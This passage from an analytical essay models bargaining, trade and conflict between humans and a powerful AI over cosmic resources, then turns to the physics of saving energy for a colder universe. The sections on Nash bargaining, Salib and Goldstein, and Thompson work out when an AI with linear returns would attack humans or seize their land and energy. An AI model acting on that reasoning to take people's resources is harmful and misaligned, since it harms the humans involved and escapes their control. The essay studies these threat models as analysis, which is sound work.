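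Growing richer can also lead a party to act on desires it never acted on when poorer. Suppose a person values x dollars spent on comforts at √x and y dollars spent on a grand project at 0.025y. The first $400 all goes to comforts. After that, another dollar spent on comforts adds less than the 0.025 it would add if spent on the project, so every further dollar goes to the project. This person seems to have diminishing returns when poor and linear returns when rich. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people might want to collect galaxies "like stamps," and points out that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does.

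A society may not have diminishing returns to resources even if each of its members does. *Superintelligence 25* discusses Bostrom's claim that the endowment holds plenty for everyone, and objects that people who care about total welfare could keep creating new individuals until there was no longer plenty. Parties with linear returns may also end up owning most of the endowment, because they are more willing to give up safe resources near home for a larger but riskier claim far away.

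### Why the more easily satisfied side gets less

Being easy to satisfy makes a party cheap to accommodate, but it can also weaken that party's bargaining position. The equal split of gains used earlier for the closing frontier is the linear case of Nash's solution. Baqaee (2011), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement:

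(V_H(h) − d_H) × (V_A(1 − h) − d_A)

Here h is the humans' share of a total of 1. V_H and V_A are the values that humans and the AI place on their shares, and d_H and d_A are the values they would get without an agreement.

Suppose that conflict would leave the AI with 0.9 and humans with 0.001, and destroy the rest. If both have linear returns, the product is (h − 0.001)(0.1 − h). It is largest halfway between 0.001 and 0.1, so humans get about 0.05. If humans have logarithmic returns, their gain is ln(h) − ln(0.001), or ln(1000h), and the product becomes

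ln(1000h) × (0.1 − h)

This is largest where (0.1 − h)/h = ln(1000h), which gives humans about 0.024.

Humans now get less because they would lose a lot if the talks failed and would gain little by holding out for more. Cutting their share from the linear split's 0.05 to 0.024 reduces their gain by only 19 percent, because the first small part of the share is worth the most to them. It raises the AI's gain by 54 percent. The change is an improvement under Nash's rule because the AI's gain rises by a larger proportion than the humans' gain falls.

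| Humans' returns | AI's returns | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.024 | 0.976 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Linear up to 0.05, then no further value | Linear | 0.050 | 0.950 |

Giving the AI logarithmic returns too makes almost no difference, because it is choosing between 0.9 and slightly more than 0.9, and a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over such a short range.

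In the last row, humans want nothing beyond 0.05, yet they get twice as much as humans with logarithmic returns, who always want more. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) explains why this can happen. A party's risk aversion weakens its position in Nash's model only if it applies to bad outcomes, such as a breakdown in the talks, and not just to gambles between good ones.

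A worse fallback also hurts a cautious party more. If conflict would leave humans with 0.0001 of the resources instead of 0.001, their negotiated share falls from 0.024 to 0.016 with logarithmic returns, but hardly changes with linear returns. However, Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that caution can get a party better terms if the deal might leave it worse off than no deal. Humans could be in this position if they suspected that the AI would break its promises.

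The humans in this example may not mind the lower share, since 0.024 of the endowment is still about 480 million galaxies. Both parties gain from agreeing only because they avoid the destruction. If conflict destroyed nothing and both sides knew how it would end, no split of a single uniform resource could leave both better off than fighting would, even with diminishing returns. Diminishing returns give them another reason to agree only when the outcome is uncertain, as in the earlier 100-galaxy example.

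### Whether abundance weakens the motive to fight

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of much greater wealth weakens the motive to seize it. A party that expects a fair share to increase its resources a thousandfold has little reason to risk conflict over a larger share.

Suppose two parties each hold half of a total that is about to grow. A party can accept half of the new total, or try to take 90 percent and keep only its original holding if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

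| New total | Linear returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the old | 56% | 92% |
| 1.5 times the old | 29% | 41% |
| Same as the old | Any chance | Any chance |

Abundance discourages both kinds of party from attacking, though it works much better on those with diminishing returns. Both are deterred by the prospect of missing out on growth, but at saturation there is no growth left to miss. Deterrence would then require that an attacker lose some of what it already owned if the attack failed.

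Drexler recognizes that the argument depends on when the parties decide. Someone who earns $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. Once they were used to having $100 million, they might start to care about the difference. He therefore has in mind a single decision that the parties make before the expansion. He also concedes that a desire for power over others would remain a problem however rich everyone became.

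### Gains that do not depend on diminishing returns

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* says that humans and AI systems would have nothing to trade if they were two united coalitions, both with linear returns and neither discounting the future. The one exception it allows is reducing risks that could wipe out both. This is too pessimistic, because the two could still differ in which galaxies they prefer, what they know or what they are good at. Both could gain in at least seven ways, but some of these would stop working at saturation.

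| Source of gain | Example | At saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Splitting the cost of an enormous simulation | Ends when they have learned what they want to know |
| Shared security | Guarding against hostile aliens | Lasts as long as the danger does |
| Shared values | Both care somewhat about the same thing | Lasts |
| Different tastes in resources | One prefers nearby galaxies | One exchange, with lasting benefits |
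| Goods that serve both | One structure that satisfies two different goals | Lasts if such goods exist |
| Different skills | Each does the work that costs it least | Ends if both can use the same best machines |
| Different beliefs | A bet on whether aliens hold a distant galaxy | Ends when they agree on the odds |

Humans and an AI could both gain from trade simply because they value resources differently. Suppose each owns 5 nearby galaxies and 45 distant ones. The AI values every galaxy at 1, while humans value nearby ones at 10 and distant ones at 1. If humans traded 25 distant galaxies for the AI's 5 nearby ones, the value of their holdings would rise from 95 to 120 and the AI's from 50 to 70, with the same total number of galaxies. Forethought expects differences over location, types of resource and attitudes to risk to persist even after technology has reached its limits. Differences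 in patience could also persist and allow another kind of trade.

Goods that serve two goals at once are less promising. A party that owns a share s of everything could at best multiply what it gets by 1/s, which would happen if the other party's resources served its goals as well as its own resources do. An AI that owned 95 percent could therefore gain about 5 percent at most. That would require one use of matter to be nearly ideal for both parties, which Forethought considers unlikely if each wants something very specific. Similar goals may make such a use harder to find. For example, two people who want to build temples to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares mainly about nature.

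Someone might object that the parties would eventually use up these opportunities, since only a limited number of trades would benefit both and sensible parties would make those first. After billions of years, they would have made every worthwhile swap of galaxies and built every worthwhile joint computer, so the only thing left to dispute would be how to divide the resources.

The objection is probably right about new trades, but the benefits of old ones can continue. These benefits discourage an attack only if they depend on the other party's survival. An AI that had already received its 25 distant galaxies would keep them even if it attacked the humans, so the completed trade gives it no reason to hold back. An AI that relied on humans to guard part of a shared border would lose their help if it attacked them. Even a continuing benefit may be too small to prevent an attack, because a party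 that conquered everything could use all the resources for its own goals.

### Paying together for what everyone values

Shared values could produce much larger gains when there are many owners. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person could fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilizations. Acting alone, each person therefore chooses simulations and gets a value of 1. If everyone chose civilizations instead, each person would get a value of a thousandth from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000 in total.

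This requires no new matter or inventions, so saturation would not prevent it. But it does require enough owners. Suppose that party i values a unit of resources spent on the shared good at mᵢ times a unit spent on its own private good, with mᵢ below 1. Some shift toward the shared good can benefit everyone if

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ > 1

The sum is 1,000 for the million galaxy owners but only 0.002 for two united coalitions with the same values, so neither coalition could persuade the other to contribute. Humans could still cooperate among themselves, and so could AI systems with different private goals. On this argument, there is therefore little reason to hope for a bargain between humanity and a single AI that owned nearly everything.

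Each owner would also prefer to let the others pay for shared goods. A contract that took effect only if everybody signed would fail if one person refused. If 90 percent were enough, many would hope to be among the 10 percent who didn't sign. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and wouldn't be asked to pay for it. Forethought has found no reliable voluntary solution and currently favors governments that can tax. Even a perfect system would not change the behavior of people who always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, whatever those goods cost.

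### Whether trade would restrain a stronger AI

Two arguments for AI restraint rely on humans continuing to be useful. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argue, humans and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

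Contracts add the option of trading, which gives each side 3 per round for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. This is wrong if the parties are too impatient, because then no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of b per round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − b), which reaches 5,000 only if b is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000.

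Cooperation would be harder to sustain if both sides knew when trade would end. In the last round, striking first would be worth 5,000, while one more trade before both sides attacked would be worth 1,003. Expecting a strike in the last round, each side would have reason to strike in the round before, and so on back to the first, as in the repeated game with a known end to growth.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could last a very long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines, even if it could do the job better itself. They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less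 religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

But no party in these cases could live better by taking the resources that kept the other alive. Suppose a unit of energy supports a human who can produce 5 units of some good, while an AI could produce 10 with the same energy. Both may gain from trading as long as the human owns the energy, but the AI would gain more by taking it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if the AI is short of something humans need to survive, such as energy. They suggest that a powerful AI could overcome the shortage by building fusion reactors. At saturation, however, every source of energy would have an owner, and an AI with linear returns would always want more.

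Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes a bleaker assumption, that humans can neither punish a superintelligence nor escape from it. It could still choose to tax them instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose all they make have little reason to work. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have mostly stopped producing, and T what it could collect every year in taxes. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is at least as good if

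δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, a discount factor of two-thirds is enough. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, since it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan.

Once humans produce nothing that the AI wants, T and s are both zero. The condition becomes δS ≥ S, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy if humans still own anything worth taking. In practice the case for seizure is even stronger, because the AI could use the land and energy itself. This would raise its income in every later year, and the more patient it was, the more it would value that income. Two other safeguards that Thompson describes, moving to a rival AI and threatening to stop producing, would also fail if nobody wanted what humans made.

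Thompson replies that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that humans could pay it to avoid harming them by accident. That might work with an AI that already had enough, but if an AI wanted every galaxy, humans could offer it only the resources they were trying to keep.

Unless the AI cared about them, such humans would be safe only if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking their share. This would be easier to ensure if they wanted little. An AI could gain a lot by taking a few hundred million galaxies, but humans who were content with one would only have to make sure that an attack would lose the AI more than one galaxy's worth of resources.

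## Whether to save energy for a colder universe

A galaxy's value to its owner may depend on when the owner uses it. The universe gets colder as it expands, and a computer in colder surroundings needs less energy to erase information. An owner who wanted to do as much computing as possible with a fixed stock of energy might therefore do best to wait a trillion years before using it. This depends on which resources computing uses up.

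### What it costs to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, derives this limit from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has an entropy, or disorder, of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

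The limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and about a hundredth of that at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of today's sky. Based on figures in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), a modern logic gate uses about 230,000 times the room-temperature limit each time it switches.

A computer can avoid most erasures. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that it can save all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backward to its starting state. This kind of reversible computing has no minimum energy use per step. But every real memory picks up errors, and clearing them means erasing bits. A civilization with finite memory also has to erase old results to make room for new ones.

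### How cold the sky will get

The sky's temperature comes from the cosmic microwave background and falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor, so once distances double every 12 billion years, the temperature will halve in the same time.

The universe cannot keep cooling forever if dark energy is a cosmological constant. Accelerating expansion surrounds every observer with a horizon, beyond which nothing can ever reach them, and in theory this horizon gives off faint radiation. Sandberg and colleagues put its temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin and estimate that the background radiation will cool to this temperature in 1.4 trillion years. (Gurses gives 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, using the slower expansion rate that the universe is approaching.) After that, the energy needed to erase a bit stays the same.

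If dark energy is weakening instead, there may be no such floor. Vakili finds that when w is constant and above −1, the energy requirement implied by the horizon's temperature keeps falling in inverse proportion to time.

### Dyson's plan to live forever

In *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) thought that cooling might let life continue forever. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a colder copy of a living being would have the same experiences, only more slowly. A being at a tenth of the temperature would think a tenth as fast and use a hundredth of the power, so each thought would take a tenth of the energy.

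The difficulty is getting rid of heat. The power a being uses falls as the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls as the cube, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the being sleeps for longer and longer periods while continuing to radiate. Suppose that its temperature falls as t⁻ᵖ and that the fraction of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. Then

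total experience ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt

total energy used ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

If p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2, total experience grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite. If p is 0.4, for example, each 32-fold increase in time doubles the total experience and uses half of the remaining energy.

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion was accelerating. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that his plan fails in an accelerating universe, because nothing can run below the horizon's temperature without a refrigerator, which uses energy. With a minimum temperature, each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. No one could live off the horizon's radiation either, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the body would gain.

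They thought hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. A sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. A civilization with finite memory must also keep erasing old data unless it only reshuffles what it already has. Even so, they estimated that physics would allow a civilization to last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

*The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013) reports that Dyson replied that the core of his argument would survive if life were analog instead of digital. But the plan still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

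### The case for sleeping first

Sandberg and colleagues asked how a civilization could get the most computing from a finite supply of resources, rather than how it could live forever. Their answer was aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season. The civilization would gather resources, stay dormant while the universe cooled, and then start to compute. They offered this as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

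Today's sky is about 10³⁰ times hotter than the lowest temperature the universe will reach, so a joule used at that temperature could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. At that rate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would power about a hundred times more computing than the whole observable universe could power now.

But a working computer warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization the size of a supercluster, 326 million light-years across, that radiates its waste heat from its outer surface. Using one watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, ten billion billion times hotter than the floor. The temperature rises as the fourth root of the power, so using a fixed stock of energy 10,000 times more slowly lowers the temperature tenfold and allows ten times as many erasures. The table shows three cases in which the civilization uses up all the ordinary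 matter in the supercluster. The last column compares each with erasing bits at today's 2.7 kelvin.

| Plan | Temperature (K) | Power (W) | Erasures | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish within 10³³ years, in case protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 times |
| Run at the temperature where further cooling stops reducing memory errors | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹³ | 270 million times |
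| Run close to the floor | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ times |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but their power and temperature figures imply about 10⁹⁰. The last case is little more than a curiosity, because the civilization would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape and would take around 10¹³⁰ years to use up its whole supply. They call the middle case more realistic, although it lasts 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years and requires protons to be very stable. The expected gain from waiting is therefore closer to 10⁸ than to 10³⁰.

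A civilization that gains by waiting has no reason to wait forever, because the temperature floor means there is nothing more to gain after 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it could sensibly start using its energy much earlier, after about 270 billion years, when the sky reaches 10⁻⁸ kelvin. Below that temperature, most memory errors would come from quantum effects, which cooling does not reduce.

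Waiting would waste little energy. By their estimate, an average star radiates away less than 0.1 percent of its mass over its lifetime. This loss is negligible if the civilization can convert matter completely into energy. If it could only use fusion, which releases about 0.7 percent of the mass of hydrogen, the loss would be more than a tenth of the supply, which is still small compared with a hundred-million-fold gain.

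The plan also assumes that the civilization has solved its coordination problems. Sandberg and colleagues treat each civilization as a single decision-maker, even though some of its members may be less patient than others. Colonies that had lost contact with one another would have to keep to a plan made before they set out. Automatic systems would keep running to stop anyone inside or outside the civilization from using the stored energy early, which raises the problem of rivalry over it.

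### Why energy is the wrong thing to count

Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel argue in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’* (2019) that a civilization can compute now without losing anything later. Bennett and Riedel are physicists, and Hanson is an economist. Bennett worked out reversible computing, and Hanson modeled the race for the cosmic frontier.

Their objection starts from the fact that energy is conserved. Erasing a bit turns useful energy into heat, but the energy still exists. What a civilization uses up is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from thermal equilibrium. If a system has entropy S and could have at most S_max with the same energy, the number of bits it can absorb is

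(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

This formula doesn't include the outside temperature, so one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whether the sky is at 3 kelvin or close to absolute zero. A blank memory is the simplest example. A civilization with a million spare cells, all set to 0, can swap a million random bits from its working memory into them. This clears the working memory without sending any heat into the sky, and it would work equally well a trillion years from now.

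Temperature differences can do the same job. Take two identical blocks, one at 50 kelvin and the other at 10. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting heat into the cooler block. When both blocks reach 30 kelvin, the engine stops. If each block has a heat capacity c, meaning that it takes c joules to warm it by one kelvin, their combined entropy has risen by

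c ln(30²/(50 × 10)) = 0.59c

and the engine has erased 0.59c/(k ln 2) bits. No heat has left the blocks.

Landauer's limit still holds at each step. Bennett and colleagues dispute the 2017 paper's assumption that all the entropy must go into the microwave background. They say this treats a civilization's store as able to supply a lot of work but absorb hardly any entropy. Today's universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that could absorb a great deal of it.

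Sandberg and Hanson had already argued about this in 2014, in a mailing-list thread called "for the fermi paradox fans." Hanson wrote that energy is conserved, "so you don't actually ever have to spend it." Sandberg asked whether making a bit of negentropy didn't take kT ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. It does if a civilization has to produce the negentropy by dumping heat into the sky, but not if the negentropy already exists. In a later blog post, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson described existing negentropy as having no "penalty for early withdrawal."

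Bennett and colleagues also argue that cooling a computer need not waste anything. A refrigerator uses negentropy to create a temperature difference, but an ideal refrigerator could recover that negentropy by letting the cold part warm up again. Errors may be rarer in a cold computer, but the computer can be cooled without waiting for the universe to cool.

They do see a reason to compute slowly. Driving a computation forward causes a kind of friction, which costs less entropy per step the longer each step takes. If errors arise at a steady rate, however, longer steps allow more of them to build up. With τ for the time per step, the cost of a step has the form

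a/τ + bτ

where a measures the friction and b the rate of errors. The cost is lowest when τ = √(a/b). A civilization short of negentropy would run at this speed, and Hanson thinks it should start as soon as possible. It would also need to remain active enough to notice an attack and respond.

### When waiting does pay

Once the blocks are both at 30 kelvin, they can do no more work on each other. The only remaining difference is between the blocks and the sky, and here Bennett and colleagues agree that a colder sky helps. Suppose that a reservoir with heat capacity C and temperature T_R is warmer than a sky at temperature T. An ideal engine can turn a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the reservoir's heat into work, and the rest must go into the sky. This fraction falls as the reservoir cools. Adding up the work until the reservoir reaches the temperature of the sky, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the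 number of bits the engine can erase:

N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For a reservoir at 30 kelvin and a sky at 3 kelvin, the bracket is 10 − 1 − 2.30, or 6.70. For a sky at 0.03 kelvin, it is 1,000 − 1 − 6.91, or 992.1, about 148 times as much. The sky takes about 80 billion years to cool that far.

Bennett and colleagues show that someone who used the reservoir immediately could not make up the difference by continuing to draw on it as the sky cooled, because this gains almost nothing. Each time the sky cools by a small step, the engine erases a number of bits proportional to the square of that step. Halving the size of the steps quarters the erasures in each and doubles the number of steps, so the total halves. As the steps shrink toward zero, the gain disappears.

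| Strategy | Value of the bracket | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reservoir at 3 K, then follow the sky down continuously | 6.7 | 1 |
| Use it at 3 K, then wait and use it again at 0.03 K | 101.1 | 15 |
| Wait and use it only at 0.03 K | 992.1 | 148 |

The middle strategy falls far short of the last because cooling the reservoir to 3 kelvin removes nine-tenths of its heat.

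Using the two blocks to erase bits early did not reduce the total number of erasures. If the civilization had left the blocks at 50 and 10 kelvin until the sky cooled to 0.03 kelvin, they would have yielded 1,984.8 erasures in units of c/(k ln 2). Using them against each other first yields 0.6 of that total, and using them against the cold sky afterward yields the remaining 1,984.2.

Even a civilization with only a uniform warm reservoir might not have to wait. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could build an insulated box around some empty space and use the background radiation trapped inside as a cold reservoir. Because the civilization would still control the radiation, it could in principle reverse the process later and lose nothing. It could keep building boxes as long as it found more matter for the walls.

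They conclude that a civilization has reason to wait only once it controls all accessible matter and that matter has reached equilibrium. Its control must be good enough to prevent heat from flowing wastefully within the matter or between the matter and the sky. The same reasoning applies to anything else that uses up negentropy, such as moving stars to make a work of art.

### What is left of the argument

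Bennett and colleagues are right that a civilization need not be dormant while it waits. But in the example of the blocks, the early erasures made up only 0.03 percent of the total. The cold sky at the end still made nearly all the erasures possible. The rebuttal therefore shows that a civilization can do some things now without giving up anything later. This is enough to undermine the 2017 explanation for why we see no aliens, but a civilization still gains by keeping most of its heat for later.

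That advantage depends on storing heat almost perfectly for billions of years. Any heat that leaks into space now is wasted at today's temperature. Trapping the background radiation would also take a lot of work, since a cubic meter of space contains only about 400 million of its photons, and each can absorb very little entropy.

Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model might overturn both arguments. Their own model treats the sky as an unlimited place to put heat, but a finite region of space contains a finite number of photons, and heat flows into them more slowly as they thin out. The coldest cases also require photons to be almost exactly massless. A mass above roughly 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts would matter, but experiments have ruled out only masses above 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts.

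Black holes may offer another way to avoid the wait. A black hole with the mass of a billion suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, so in principle, dropping heat into it would let each joule erase about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many bits as it can against today's sky. That exceeds the gain in the more realistic case for waiting, and such black holes already exist. Sandberg and colleagues note that black holes can act as heat sinks and that one this large will remain colder than the sky for another 520 billion years. The full benefit would be very hard to get, because each bit's worth of disorder would have to enter the hole with almost no energy.

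Sandberg told Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly, but he and his coauthors do not seem to have published a reply. Gurses accepts the rebuttal's accounting, in which a civilization can put entropy either into heat or into orderly matter. Gurses calculates that with either method, a civilization confined within one horizon can perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations in total, however long it waits, because the horizon can hold only a limited amount of entropy.

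A civilization may also have reasons to compute early that are unrelated to efficiency. A reply to the forum question *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* argues that the long-term fate of the universe is uncertain and that a civilization may need results early in order to influence it. Sandberg and colleagues agree that if growing dark energy were going to tear everything apart, it would be rational to use the energy supply before then. They expect any such event to be far enough away that waiting still makes sense.

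### Why both sides favor taking more matter

Neither argument gives a civilization a reason to leave matter unclaimed. In the 2017 plan, the civilization expands first and sleeps afterward, and every kilogram it collects becomes more valuable by the time it wakes up. It might also send distant matter home before the expansion of space carried it out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this could give a supercluster about 2,700 times its original mass if all kinds of matter could power the journey, although more than 90 percent of the matter within reach would be lost. If gas and dark matter could not serve as fuel, the yield would be at least a hundred times smaller.

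Commenters on a forum post about the paper by Sandberg and colleagues objected that a civilization that valued its future supply should at least collect dust and rescue stars about to escape from their galaxies. They argued that its neighbors might be able to see this work.

Bennett and colleagues point out that the cooling sky gives a civilization an even stronger reason to take over everything it can reach, including matter that can no longer do any work on its own. Matter at equilibrium would be worthless as a source of negentropy in a universe that stayed the same size, but in an expanding universe it will become useful again as the sky cools below its temperature. It can also provide walls for trapping radiation. Burned-out stars and cold gas would therefore be worth disputing at saturation.

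A party that needed only a certain amount of computing could wait instead of acquiring more territory, because it would need far less matter if it did the computing later. Sandberg and colleagues mention such stay-at-home civilizations but warn that expansive neighbors would put them at risk. A party with linear returns would want to both wait and expand, because waiting would make each additional kilogram worth a hundred million times as much.

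## Sharing a stock of energy that only shrinks

Waiting for a colder universe before using energy makes sense only if the energy will still be there. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light, and over very long times even dead stars may fall apart. But these losses are slow, so rivals are probably the greater danger. An owner who expects a rival to take whatever it saves has a reason to use the energy now.

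### How the supply runs down

*A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1996) calculates what happens to stars and galaxies if nobody interferes with them. The Sun will burn for about 10 billion years in all, but a star with a tenth of its mass lasts about a thousand times as long. Small stars are the most common kind, and they brighten as they age. A trillion years from now, our galaxy should therefore still give off as much light as 10 billion Suns.

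Adams and Laughlin did not yet know that the universe's expansion was accelerating. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* (Busha, Adams and colleagues, 2003) found that this acceleration isolates galaxy clusters from one another but has almost no effect inside a galaxy, where stars go on forming and burning for trillions of years. Our Local Group will lose contact with everything else in about 160 billion years. In the simulations in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* (Nagamine and Loeb), the only massive galaxy still within our reach by then is the one that forms when the Milky Way and Andromeda merge.

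| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 to 160 billion | Groups and clusters of galaxies lose contact |
| 10¹⁴ | Ordinary star formation ends and the last ordinary stars burn out |
| 10¹⁹ | Galaxies have lost most of their dead stars to space |
| 10³⁷ | Dead stars dissolve, if protons decay at the rate Adams and Laughlin assume |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | The largest black holes have evaporated |

The later dates are the least certain. *Evolving beyond z = 0* (Oh, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) simulated the universe until it was 96 billion years old and found that star formation declined. In some runs it picked up again near the end, but the paper says this was probably caused by the simulation's rules for when stars form.

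Nobody has ever seen a proton decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) looked for two kinds of decay in data from Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-ton tank of water in Japan. It found one candidate event of each kind, about what other particles would produce by chance, and concluded that a proton would take at least 4.5 × 10³³ years to decay in either way. Even if protons are stable, dead stars might not last forever. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) argues that gravity makes all dense objects slowly radiate themselves away. It estimates that neutron stars last at most about 10⁶⁸ years, and that white dwarfs, the remains of stars like the Sun, last longer but not forever. Earlier work had suggested that white dwarfs could last up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years if protons are stable.

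The whole timetable also assumes that expansion continues. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fitted a model of weakening dark energy to recent surveys, and 93.8 percent of the probability fell on versions in which the universe eventually collapses, although the version that fits best doesn't collapse. The percentage assumes the model is correct and depends on the ranges allowed for its parameters, so it isn't the overall chance that the universe will collapse.

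### Two rivals and one store

A civilization could use its energy faster than the stars release it, or slow the loss by taking stars apart. Suppose that it has a store x that nothing replenishes, that it has logarithmic returns, and that its discount factor is b. If it starts with twice as much, it can use twice as much in every period, which adds ln 2 to the value of each. Having a store of x is therefore worth (1 + b + b² + …) ln x, or ln x/(1 − b), plus a constant. If the owner uses c now, it chooses c to maximize

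ln c + (b/(1 − b)) × ln(x − c)

Using slightly more adds value now at a rate of 1/c and reduces later value at a rate of b/((1 − b)(x − c)). These rates are equal when c = (1 − b)x. If b is 0.99, the owner uses 1 percent of the remaining stock each period.

Now suppose that two such parties draw on the same store and neither can keep the other out. If the rival uses c′, each party maximizes

ln c + (b/(1 − b)) × ln(x − c − c′)

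Both use the same amount, so c′ = c, and the same comparison gives

c = (1 − b)x/(2 − b)

Each uses 0.99 percent, or 1.98 percent in total. They deplete the store almost twice as fast because half of whatever either one saves goes to the other.

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) introduced this model to study countries that fish the same waters. Stored energy doesn't reproduce as fish do, but *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) shows that these fractions don't depend on how fast the stock grows, provided it grows in proportion to its size. The same calculation works for more than two rivals.

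| Parties drawing on the store | Used in the first period | Left after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% |
| 2 | 1.98% | 14% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 50% | Almost nothing |

This race is as bad for each of two rivals as losing 26 percent of the store and then using the rest at the slower rate. They could avoid the loss by splitting the store in half, if each half were secure. Each would then use 1 percent of its own half per period, as a sole owner would.

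Without secure shares, the parties would need another way to limit each other's use. Amir and Nannerup show that the waste disappears if each party binds itself at the start to a complete schedule of use, because each can then save without fear that the other will take more, but somebody has to enforce the schedules. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, considered parties who enforce a slower pace themselves by threatening to return to the race if anyone cheats. In this example, the threat is enough if b is at least one-half and each party notices cheating within one period. But after a breach, both would gain by forgiving it and starting again, which weakens the threat.

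The race could be more severe than logarithmic returns suggest. Suppose two parties have linear returns and plan to leave a common store of energy alone until the sky is at its coldest, then take half each. Either could double its share by taking everything a year earlier, with almost no loss of efficiency. Expecting this, the other would move a year before that, and so on back to the present. If they could keep what they took safe for later use, they would only be fighting over ownership earlier. Otherwise they would have to use the energy immediately, while the sky is still warm, and would lose nearly all the benefit of waiting.

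### Guarding what is saved

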